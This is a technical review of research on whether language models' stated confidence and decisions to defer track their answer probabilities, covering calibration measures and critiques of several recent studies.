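# Do language models' stated confidence and decisions to defer track their output uncertainty?

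## Output uncertainty, stated confidence and deferral

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each item in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude build their replies by repeating this step. When the text is a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the answer letters show how strongly the model favours one option over the rest. A user can also ask the model how sure it is, or let it pass the question to someone else or leave it unanswered. Findings so far are mixed on whether the model's stated confidence and decisions to defer track these probabilities.

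Most people who use language models never see the models' output probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge whether a model's answers were right from its language alone. Participants read explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o had produced for their answers, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With the default explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's own probabilities narrowed the gap between estimated and actual accuracy.

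Developers often can't see a model's token probabilities either. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested models from six companies, and some of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, returned no token probabilities. According to an error message quoted by a contributor to the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, token probabilities are not available for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Unless developers ask such a system the same question many times, its stated confidence or its decision to defer may be the only sign of uncertainty they can get.

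### From logits to the option distribution

The vocabulary consists of tokens: words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks. Inside the network a stack of layers works on the text, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, the activations, at every token's position. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the activations at the last position into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

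pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The program that runs the model then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

A typical question in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The options are (1) Linus Pauling, (2) Michael Sugeno, (3) Kazuo Tanaka and (4) Golden Gate, and the second is correct. The prompt ends in "Answer:", so the next token should be a digit. Suppose the logits of the tokens 1 to 4 are 2, 5, 4 and 0 (invented figures). Their exponentials are 7.4, 148.4, 54.6 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 211.4, gives 0.035, 0.702, 0.258 and 0.005.

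The option distribution is the set of probabilities of the answer labels, rescaled to sum to one because other tokens, such as the word "The", also receive some of the probability. Applying softmax to the four labels' logits alone gives the same result as dividing each label's full-vocabulary probability by the sum of all four, because all tokens share one denominator. The procedure is simplest when each label is a single token. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) follows this rule for models that handle images as well as text.

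Output uncertainty is harder to measure from token probabilities when answers are free text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, pointed out that when a claim can be paraphrased in many ways, each wording can have a low probability, so token probabilities mix uncertainty about phrasing with uncertainty about the claim. Lettered or numbered options remove most of this difficulty, which is one reason so much of this research uses them.

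### Entropy, top-option probability and logit gap

Output uncertainty is the spread of the option distribution, and researchers summarise it in several ways. Entropy, in bits, uses every option:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 2 when four options are equal. Top-option probability is simply the largest of the pᵢ. The logit gap is the difference between the raw scores of the two leading options, and because the shared denominator cancels, it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

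g = z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎ = ln(p₍₁₎ / p₍₂₎)

where (1) and (2) mark the most probable and the second most probable option. In the invented award example the entropy is 1.07 bits, the top-option probability 0.70 and the logit gap 1.

These measures always rank questions by certainty in the same order when each question has two options, but their rankings can differ when each has four.

| Option distribution | Entropy (bits) | Top-option probability | Logit gap |
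|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.36 | 0.70 | 1.95 |
| 0.55, 0.43, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.92 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

The distribution with a top probability of 0.55 has lower entropy than the one with 0.70, and so counts as more certain, because two of its options have almost no probability. It counts as less certain by top-option probability and logit gap, since its other two options are close to equally likely. Top-option probability and logit gap can also disagree with each other. The distribution with a top probability of 0.40 has a larger logit gap than the one with 0.55, because its top option is twice as likely as the next.

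Variants of these measures add to the confusion. *MAQA* (2024) defines "margin" as the largest softmax value minus the second largest. This margin can never exceed 1, whereas the logit gap has no upper limit and still differs clearly between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) normalises entropy so that questions with different numbers of options can be compared.

The right summary depends on its purpose. Someone who asks a model how likely its answer is to be right is asking for a quantity on the same scale as top-option probability. Entropy is a better measure of how many options still have substantial probability. A report of 55% for the distribution led by 0.55 would match its top-option probability exactly, but judged by entropy it would be too low relative to a report of 70% for the distribution led by 0.70, which has higher entropy.

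### Stated confidence and deferral

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right. Papers also call it verbal or verbalised confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call it explicit confidence, to distinguish it from the implicit confidence derived from token probabilities. The prompt can ask for it along with the question or after the model has answered. Kumaran and colleagues asked afterwards, showing each model the question, the options and its earlier answer, and had it pick one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

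A model generates its stated confidence as text. If it outputs "80", that is because softmax gave that token a high probability. The model has one distribution over the answer options and a later one over possible confidence reports. The arithmetic doesn't make these distributions agree, so any agreement must come from what the network learned in training.

Deferral means choosing not to give one's own answer, either by delegating the question to another party or by abstaining. Ackerman's Delegate Game tests delegation by giving the model a teammate and asking it to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. On each question, the model either answers or hands over to the teammate. Kumaran and colleagues tested abstention by offering it as a fifth option, which they told models to choose if they saw no clearly correct answer. Both designs borrow from experiments that let animals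 opt out of difficult trials. Kumaran and colleagues note that, in practice, a wrong answer to a medical question usually does more harm than a refusal.

A decision to defer carries less information than a stated confidence, and it depends on more than uncertainty. A model with a 60% chance of being right should hand the question to a teammate who is right 80% of the time, but not to one who is right 40% of the time. When the alternative is to abstain, the right choice depends on how heavily errors are penalized. A model that rarely defers may therefore have a good signal of its own uncertainty but act on it only when the uncertainty is high, so which questions it defers on is more informative than how often it defers. Both studies also measured the option distribution in a separate run, before any offer to defer, because the offer can change the probabilities, for instance when a fifth option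 takes probability from the other four.

### Three separate questions

Answering one of these three questions does not settle the other two: whether a model's stated confidence tracks its output uncertainty, whether its decisions to defer track that uncertainty, and whether output uncertainty, stated confidence or deferral tracks correctness.

A model's stated confidence and deferrals can track its output uncertainty perfectly even when that uncertainty is a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. For example, a model might give its top options on four questions probabilities of 0.97, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, state those probabilities as its confidence, and defer on the last two questions. If its top option is wrong on the first two questions and right on the last two, the model confidently gives two wrong answers and defers on the only questions it would have got right. The fault is in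 the option probabilities, and reporting them accurately carries it into the stated confidence and the deferrals.

Milder versions of this occur in practice. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) examined the probability that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo assigned to the key word of each answer. The median was above 0.995 on every task except formal fallacies for GPT-4o, where it was 0.93. Accuracy rose with the probability but stayed well below it, except where the probability exceeded 0.99999. If the models had faithfully reported these probabilities as their confidence, they would have misled the user about how accurate their answers were.

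Stated confidence can also be more accurate than output uncertainty. A weak correlation between the two is therefore not necessarily a defect for a user who only wants to know whether to trust the answer. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model's reports about itself reflect what happens inside it.

### Access to the model's own probabilities

A language model probably cannot look up its own output probabilities, because of the order of computation. Softmax computes them after every layer has finished, and the program then appends the chosen token to the text without its probability. If the model answers "2" and the user then asks for a confidence rating, the network receives the same character whether its probability was 0.99 or 0.40.

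At each position, the network can use activations from lower layers at earlier positions, and the logits were computed from that same stream of activations. Ackerman therefore holds that models lack direct access to their token probabilities but plausibly have access to an upstream correlate of them. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a signal in Gemma 3 27B: information about confidence appears just after the answer, before any request for a rating, and the network retrieves it later. The signal also explains variation in stated confidence that the token probabilities do not.

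That last finding bears on an older dispute about whether human confidence is a readout of the same signal that produced the answer (a first-order account) or a separate evaluation of the answer (a second-order account). Only a separate evaluation would let a system recognize that it has probably just made a mistake. For a language model, a first-order account predicts that stated confidence will stay close to output uncertainty, while a second-order account allows the two to differ in useful ways.

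However, a match between stated confidence and output uncertainty does not prove that a model has access to that uncertainty. An obscure question may flatten the option distribution and also draw a low confidence report, simply because obscure questions look hard to anyone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) showed that such surface cues could explain the results of an earlier experiment, in which Llama 3.1 models learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models or better.

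Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, studied the same problem by comparing models. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and recorded which sentence each model assigned the higher probability and which it picked when asked. Both methods beat chance, but they agreed only weakly with each other. After accounting for similarity between models, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted another model's, even when the two differed only in their random starting point. The tests covered grammar and word prediction, so they do not show that confidence in a factual answer works the same way, but anyone who claims that such confidence rests on privileged access needs to provide evidence for it.

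### Early work, 2022–2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed that the option distribution can be a good measure of confidence. Working at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters, they found that the largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, so that answers given 80% probability were right about 80% of the time. This required showing the model the lettered options before it chose, and replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. The researchers also devised a measure called P(True), for which the model proposes an answer, a second prompt asks whether the answer is true, and the probability of "True" is the measure of confidence. They also trained models to predict which questions they could answer, but acknowledged that a model might be learning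 how hard a question is in general.

In the same year, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in words. They trained it on about 10,000 arithmetic answers, each labelled with GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem, and then tested it on unfamiliar types. Stated confidence was more accurate on problems with several correct answers, with a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms) against 37.4 for the answer's probability. The answer's probability was more accurate on multiplication and division, with an error of 10.4 against 15.5 for stated confidence.

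In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted five chat models to state their confidence, without any special training. All five had been fine-tuned on human feedback, which earlier work suggested might worsen the calibration of token probabilities. Those probabilities were unavailable for many of the models, so the researchers estimated answer probabilities from ten sampled answers. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 0.024 on average, while its estimated answer probabilities differed by 0.078. However, the estimated probabilities were slightly better at identifying which answers were worth keeping, scoring 0.950 against 0.937 for stated confidence.

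Later comparisons have not settled whether stated confidence or token probabilities are the better signal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares Tian and colleagues' result with a 2024 study by Ni and others that favoured token probabilities on less common questions. It finds that which signal does better can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

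## Studies that correlate stated confidence with answer probabilities

Researchers test whether stated confidence tracks output uncertainty by measuring both on the same questions and correlating them. For large chat models answering multiple-choice questions, most correlation coefficients fall between 0.1 and 0.5. These models tend to state higher confidence when they give their chosen option a higher probability, but there are many exceptions.

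Some studies report Pearson's r, which measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line. Others report Spearman's ρ, which applies the same formula to ranks and so depends only on the order of the questions under each signal. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when there is no such relationship.

### What a correlation of 0.35 means

Squaring Pearson's r gives the share of the variance in one signal that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. For r = 0.35, this is about 12%. Predicting stated confidence from the token probability would give a typical error only 6% smaller than guessing the average every time. If both signals follow bell curves and we pick two questions at random, the one with the higher token probability also gets the higher stated confidence 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

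The coefficient ignores overall level. A model that always stated 20 points less than its top-option probability would have a correlation of 1.

Averaging can make a weak relationship look strong. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) correlated stated confidence with answer probability question by question, and again after grouping the questions into ten bins. The question-level correlations were small. The binned ones were much higher, except for ChatGPT on one dataset. This increase is expected because averaging cancels most of the scatter within each bin. If the relationship is linear and r is 0.35 across 1,000 questions, the averages of ten bins of 100 correlate at about 0.96. A chart of bin averages is therefore a poor guide to how well the two measures agree on any single question.

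### Certainty phrases, from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, compared six models on five sets of multiple-choice questions covering common sense, riddles and science. They recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options summed to one. In a second prompt, they showed the model the question, the options and its answer, and asked how certain it was of that answer, on a six-point scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain". They attributed the answer to "a language model" to stop models from favouring their own answers.

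GPT-4's Spearman correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.47 across the five sets. The correlations were 0.25 to 0.40 for the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003, 0.13 to 0.19 for text-davinci-002, and close to zero for the original GPT-3. Two small open models, Phi-2 and Zephyr-7B, scored between −0.14 and 0.15, and some of their replies did not contain a usable certainty phrase. Kumar and colleagues describe every coefficient as statistically significant, but Phi-2's 0.00 on the riddles can't be. They suggest that training on human feedback may explain the better results of the later OpenAI models, but the study did not separate its effect from those of other differences between the models.

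Stated confidence and answer probability can differ widely on individual questions. Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 gave "School" a probability of 0.99 but rated itself "not certain". Asked where one would worry about finding a cavity, it gave "teeth" a probability of only 0.69 but rated itself "very certain". The "not certain" rating is arguably sensible, because nobody can know where a stranger met a friend, even though "School" may be the best of the options.

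### Calibrated token confidence

Kumaran and colleagues asked the model to choose one of ten confidence classes after it had answered. They compared this stated confidence with the raw probability of the chosen option and with its calibrated token confidence, which they obtained by temperature scaling. This method divides every logit by a constant T before applying softmax. They chose T on 1,000 separate questions to minimise the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of confidence. For GPT-4o, T was 4.1, which makes the probabilities of the options considerably more even.

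The test set was 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions that the researchers had converted to four options each.

| Model | Pearson's r with calibrated token confidence | Pearson's r with raw probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Calibrated token confidence accounts for 10% to 19% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with 2% to 5% for the raw probability. A likely reason is that raw probabilities are mostly close to 1, which leaves little variation for a linear fit to capture.

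Temperature scaling can also change which of two questions counts as more certain. Two distributions from the earlier comparison of uncertainty measures, (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and (0.55, 0.43, 0.01, 0.01), show how. With T at 4.1, the top probability falls from 0.70 to 0.35 in the first but only from 0.55 to 0.37 in the second. Scaling moves probability towards the least likely options, and the second distribution's top answer loses less because two of its other options start at only 0.01. Spearman's ρ would stay the same if scaling preserved the order of questions, but it rose with calibration from a range of 0.17–0.47 to 0.23–0.51. A correlation with calibrated token confidence can therefore differ from a correlation with the model's actual output probabilities, so readers need to check which one a study reports.

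### A second set of models and two ways of asking

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) extended the comparison to newer models and a second question set, ten-option science and technology questions from MMLU-Pro. He told the models to answer without reasoning. After the answer, he asked in separate calls for confidence as one of the ten classes and as a whole number from 0 to 100. The table gives Spearman correlations, and "token" means calibrated token confidence.

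| Question set | Model | Class and token | Number and token | Class and number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.03 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
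| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Kumar and colleagues saw an improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but here the newest of the four models, Gemma 4, has the lowest correlations on SimpleQA. The correlation for a single model also varies between benchmarks. Gemma 3's numerical confidence correlates with its token confidence at 0.33 on SimpleQA and −0.11 on MMLU-Pro. Kumaran found that calibrated token confidence explained between 0.5% and 16% of the variation in stated confidence, depending on the model, the questions and the form of the reply.

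The last column, which may matter most for interpreting the others, compares two reports by the same model about the same answer. Even these correlate at 0.51 at best, so neither can be expected to match the model's token probabilities closely.

### Words or numbers

With text-davinci-003, Kumar and colleagues found almost the same correlation, averaged over the five question sets, when the prompt offered phrases (0.32) as when it offered numbers (0.31). This result did not support their reason for preferring phrases, which was that they expected models to interpret "fairly certain" more consistently than a point on a numerical scale. In Kumaran's data, numbers did clearly better than phrases for GPT-4o and Qwen on SimpleQA, made no difference for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, and did worse for Gemma 4 on both sets. However, his phrase classes also included numbers, since the prompt printed a range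 of probabilities beside each phrase, such as 0.8–0.9 beside "Highly likely".

Researchers also have to rank confidence phrases before they can correlate them with probabilities. Kumar and colleagues ranked "moderately certain" above "somewhat certain", and "not certain" above "very uncertain". A model that ordered these phrases differently would have had a lower correlation even if it used them just as consistently. The models chose all of these replies from a fixed list. In ordinary prose, a model may use hedges such as "probably" or "I believe" out of politeness or habit, so a correlation for replies chosen from a list does not carry over to them.

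### The I-CALM validity check

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a way to prompt models to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. The method relies on stated confidence, so they first checked stated confidence against token probabilities. They gave GPT-4o mini 7,870 MMLU-Pro questions from nine disciplines, with four to ten options per question. The prompt included worked examples and asked for the answer's letter and a confidence between 0 and 1 in the same reply. They asked each question ten times, took the median stated confidence and the median probability of the letter, and repeated the procedure with five wordings of the prompt.

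Zong and colleagues compared the two signals on these questions by ECE and by Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. They did not report a correlation between the signals, so this check is not evidence of one. Stated confidence had slightly lower (better) Brier scores in most disciplines. In biology, for example, it scored 0.168 against 0.180 for the letter's probability with the first wording.

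Two signals can have the same Brier score and ECE and still be uncorrelated. Suppose a model gets two questions right and then two wrong. One signal gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. Each has a Brier score of 0.13 and an ECE of 0.05, but the correlation between them is zero. The check therefore suggests that stated confidence can replace the letter's probability as a forecast of accuracy across many questions, but it doesn't show whether the two agree on any particular question.

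The forecasts also differed more than Zong and colleagues suggest when they call the differences in ECE small. In engineering, the ECE was 0.47 to 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.30 to 0.34 for the letter's probability. The law results appear to contain an error. With four of the five wordings, the letter's probability has a Brier score of at least 0.55 but an ECE of about 0.25. The model got 61% of the law questions wrong, so claiming 100% every time would have given it 0.61 on both measures. A Brier score that close to 0.61 cannot occur with such a low ECE.

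Zong and colleagues did report correlations for a different test, in which GPT-4o mini wrote short free-text answers to 14,267 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. Because there were no options to choose from, the token measure was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Its Pearson correlation with stated confidence was between 0.52 and 0.55 across four wordings, or about 29% shared variance.

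This figure may be higher than those for multiple-choice questions for several reasons. PopQA includes many obscure facts, and a wider spread of difficulty tends to raise a correlation. The model also gave its confidence in the same reply as its answer. If it first wrote "I don't know", the prompt asked for a best guess and a confidence in that guess. Having just written "I don't know" could lower both the probability of the guess and the stated confidence.

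### Why the correlations are low

Models often give only a few distinct replies, commonly round numbers, and this limits how high the correlation can go. GPT-4's replies to Kumar and colleagues were mostly "very certain" or "fairly certain". If a model uses only two replies, and a share p of the questions gets the more common one, the highest possible Spearman correlation with a signal that has no ties is

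ρ_max = √(3p(1 − p))

The highest possible correlation is 0.87 when the replies split evenly between two values and 0.52 when 90% are the same. On MMLU-Pro, 98.6% of Gemma 4's valid numerical replies were 100, which lowers the maximum to about 0.20. The observed correlation of 0.10 therefore shows that Gemma 4's numerical replies convey hardly any of its uncertainty, but it is very little evidence about whether the model has access to that uncertainty.

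The token probability may also be an unreliable reference. Kumaran and colleagues ran GPT-4o twenty times on each question with the options in different positions, and found that the order systematically affected its accuracy and confidence. When they let GPT-4o abstain and told it that some questions might have no correct answer, its original choice remained the most probable of the four answers on only 82% of questions. Option probabilities from a single prompt therefore partly reflect its layout and wording, and a later confidence report would not necessarily reproduce those effects.

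A reference probability is even harder to define for reasoning models, because the chain of thought has usually settled the answer before they give it, leaving its probability close to 1. Kumaran therefore interrupted the reasoning 95% of the way through and measured the probabilities of the answer options at that point. For Gemini 3 Flash on a set of difficult graduate-level questions, these probabilities were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so he had to measure them after the reasoning had finished.

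Semantic entropy is a possible alternative to token probability. Researchers compute it by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the entropy across the groups. On a multiple-choice question answered without reasoning, the groups are the options, so with enough samples the result approaches the entropy of the option distribution. With reasoning, it also captures cases where different chains of thought lead to different answers. Kumaran cites semantic entropy among the measures that may suit reasoning models better, although his own comparisons used token probabilities. A reasoning model's stated confidence could therefore correlate weakly with its final-token probability but more strongly with semantic entropy.

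Finally, stated confidence and the option distribution may measure different things. The distribution gives the probability of each option relative to the others, whereas the confidence prompt is about whether one particular answer is true. In most of these studies, the model sees that answer before it states its confidence. GPT-4's uncertainty about where someone met their best friend fits this explanation.

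Correlations alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, confidence stated as classes and confidence stated as numbers correlate at 0.51 with each other, and at 0.33 and 0.51 respectively with token confidence. A single underlying certainty could produce these values if it correlated at 0.57 with the classes, 0.89 with the numbers and 0.57 with token confidence, because the correlation between any two measures would then be the product of their correlations with that certainty. Two distinct but overlapping signals could produce the same values.

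Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence explains and found that the remainder still predicted whether a model would later withhold its answer. Pure noise would not predict this, so the result counts against noise in the replies as the whole explanation. It does not by itself establish a separate signal, because if token confidence is an unreliable measure of output uncertainty, the remainder would still contain some of that uncertainty.

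## Experiments that vary the scale, the prompt or the questions

Stated confidence may correlate weakly with output uncertainty because of the model itself, but the reply scale, the prompt's wording and the choice of questions also affect the correlation. Researchers can vary these three factors while keeping the model the same.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, focused on the scale. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and two Qwen3 models with 235 billion and 30 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU (four-option questions on 57 subjects), 1,319 from GSM8K (school mathematics problems with numerical answers) and 817 from TruthfulQA (multiple-choice questions that target common misconceptions). Each model gave its answer and then, in the same reply, its confidence as an integer. The prompt always defined the lowest number as no confidence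 and the highest as absolute certainty.

The study measures how well stated confidence tracks correctness rather than output uncertainty, because it did not record the option distribution. It is still relevant because a scale that a model uses poorly would weaken the correlation between stated confidence and any other measure, including output uncertainty.

### Round numbers

On the usual 0–100 scale, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers. Each model's three most common replies covered between 78.2% (Maverick) and 92.1% (Gemini) of questions.

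| Model | Most common reply | Share of replies | Accuracy on those replies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 72% |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 68% |

Gemini gave the maximum confidence, 100, on 68.4% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct. Its overall accuracy was 78%, so about 76% of its other answers must have been correct. A confidence of 100 was therefore almost useless for identifying which answers were more likely to be correct.

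Clustering of this degree cannot explain correlations as low as 0.1 to 0.5. The formula given earlier for the highest possible Spearman correlation with two replies extends to any number of them:

ρ_max = √(1 − Σᵢ pᵢ³)

where pᵢ is the share of questions that get reply i. For Gemini this comes to about 0.82, and for the other five models it is higher. Round numbers become a serious obstacle only when nearly all the replies are the same.

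### More steps, raised lower bounds and odd ranges

Dai and Wang judged each scale mainly by two measures, meta-d′ and the M-ratio. Meta-d′ measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, a measure of performance on the task. Before calculating either, they rescaled all replies to a range of 0 to 1. The table shows the average M-ratio across the three datasets for five of the ranges.

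| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model, including Llama 3 8B, which Dai and Wang added only for this comparison. The 0–10 and 0–50 scales fell in between, each averaging 0.77 against 0.82 for 0–20. Research on human respondents has usually found that five to seven categories work best. Dai and Wang suggest that the difference arises because token frequencies shape a model's replies, whereas effort and fatigue limit people's.

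Raising the scale's lower bound to 20 made no significant difference. A lower bound of 40 reduced the M-ratio significantly for every model except Gemini, and a lower bound of 60 reduced it for all six. The models did not spread their replies across the new range. On the 60–100 scale, the middle 90% of Qwen3 30B's replies covered 3.1% of the range, or just over one point.

Unusual ranges such as 0–73, 14–86 and 7–79 lowered the M-ratio by 0.06 to 0.10. About a fifth of the numbers in these ranges are multiples of five, yet multiples of five made up 69% to 83% of replies. Even changing the usual 0–100 range to 0–97 lowered every model's M-ratio by 0.02, which suggests that models use 100 as a special marker of certainty.

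Models gave numbers outside the range most often when it was 3–38, with between 8.6% (GPT-5.2) and 21.2% (Qwen3 30B) of replies missing it by more than 5% of its width. Dai and Wang excluded replies in the wrong format, but they do not explain how they treated numbers outside the range. If they kept these numbers, a reply of 90 would become 2.49 after rescaling and count as extremely confident, which could account for part of the fall in the M-ratio.

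### How the study calculated meta-d′

These results depend on a measure that appears to be faulty. The paper gives the following two formulas:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H₁) − Φ⁻¹(F₁)

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H₂) − Φ⁻¹(F₂)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a z-score. In both formulas, H is the share of right answers with confidence above a cut-off, and F is the corresponding share of wrong answers. In a two-choice task, standard d′ measures how well the answers themselves distinguish the two kinds of question, without using confidence. As printed, the M-ratio compares one cut-off on the confidence scale with another, and it would be 1 for every model if the two cut-offs were the same.

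The published results also suggest that this d′ does not measure task performance. Dividing each model's meta-d′ by its M-ratio on the 0–100 scale gives a d′ between 1.92 and 2.01 for all six models, although their accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. In a two-choice task with no bias towards either answer, those accuracies would give d′ values of 0.94 and 1.76.

For Llama 4 Scout, switching from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale raised meta-d′ by 2%, from 1.52 to 1.55, but raised the M-ratio by 9%. Most of the increase in the M-ratio therefore came from a smaller d′, even though the model's accuracy barely changed.

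Meta-d′ has a separate problem, because the same cut-off selects different replies on each scale. Dai and Wang used cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95 after rescaling, but their tables list one value per condition without the cut-off used. The replies above 0.9 are 91 to 100 on the 0–100 scale, 19 and 20 on the 0–20 scale, and only the top number on the 0–10 and 0–5 scales. A reply of 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but 0.875 on the 60–100 scale. A model that ignored the new lower bound and gave the same replies could therefore get a different meta-d′.

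### What AUROC and ECE show

AUROC measures how well a signal separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It would avoid the problem with cut-offs because it uses the order of all the replies. Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale, so it provides no evidence that the 0–20 scale is better. On the 0–100 scale, it ranges from 0.74 for Qwen3 30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2.

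ECE was lowest on the 0–20 scale for all six models, 0.02 to 0.04 below its value on the 0–100 scale. However, this advantage depends on how the replies are binned. The main analysis used ten bins of equal width, which leaves most bins nearly empty when replies cluster near the top of the scale. For two models on MMLU, Dai and Wang also used ten bins with equal numbers of questions. With these bins, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.051 on the 0–100 scale and from 0.054 to 0.048 on the 0–20 scale, which nearly closed the gap between the scales. For Maverick, the 0–20 scale's advantage shrank from 0.033 to 0.003.

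Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Gemini's AUROC of 0.79 is too high for its other results. Its answers rated 100 were little better than the rest, so its average AUROC over the three datasets could not have exceeded about 0.62, even if its lower ratings had ranked the remaining answers perfectly. The reported entropy of its replies, 0.95 bits, is too low. The most common reply has a share of 68.4%, the next two together 23.7%, and all others 7.9%. These three groups alone have an entropy of 1.16 bits, and splitting them into individual replies can only increase it. Qwen3 30B's overall accuracy is 68% in the main results, but its accuracies on the three datasets average 64%.

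Other studies also found that stated confidence clusters on a few values, and this finding does not depend on meta-d′. The advantage of the 0–20 scale is much less certain. Testing it properly would require calculating AUROC for every scale from the original replies.

### Temperature, wording and the logits of the confidence number

Dai and Wang ran most of their tests at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. They repeated the comparison of the 0–20 and 0–100 scales on MMLU at temperatures of 0.3 and 1, which make replies more varied. Multiples of five became slightly less common on the 0–100 scale, falling from 94.2% to 88.1% of GPT-5.2's replies at temperature 1. The 0–20 scale's advantage in M-ratio stayed at 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for Maverick.

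They also tried two other prompts with GPT-5.2. One told it to act as a well-calibrated forecaster, and the other reversed the scale so that the lowest number meant certainty. The advantage was again 0.03 each time. This consistency is surprising because GPT-5.2 got only about 150 of the 1,000 MMLU questions wrong, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.05 for each M-ratio. Reusing the same questions cancels some of that error, but the difference would probably still vary a little. The repetitions also share the same questionable measure, so they cannot confirm that the advantage is real.

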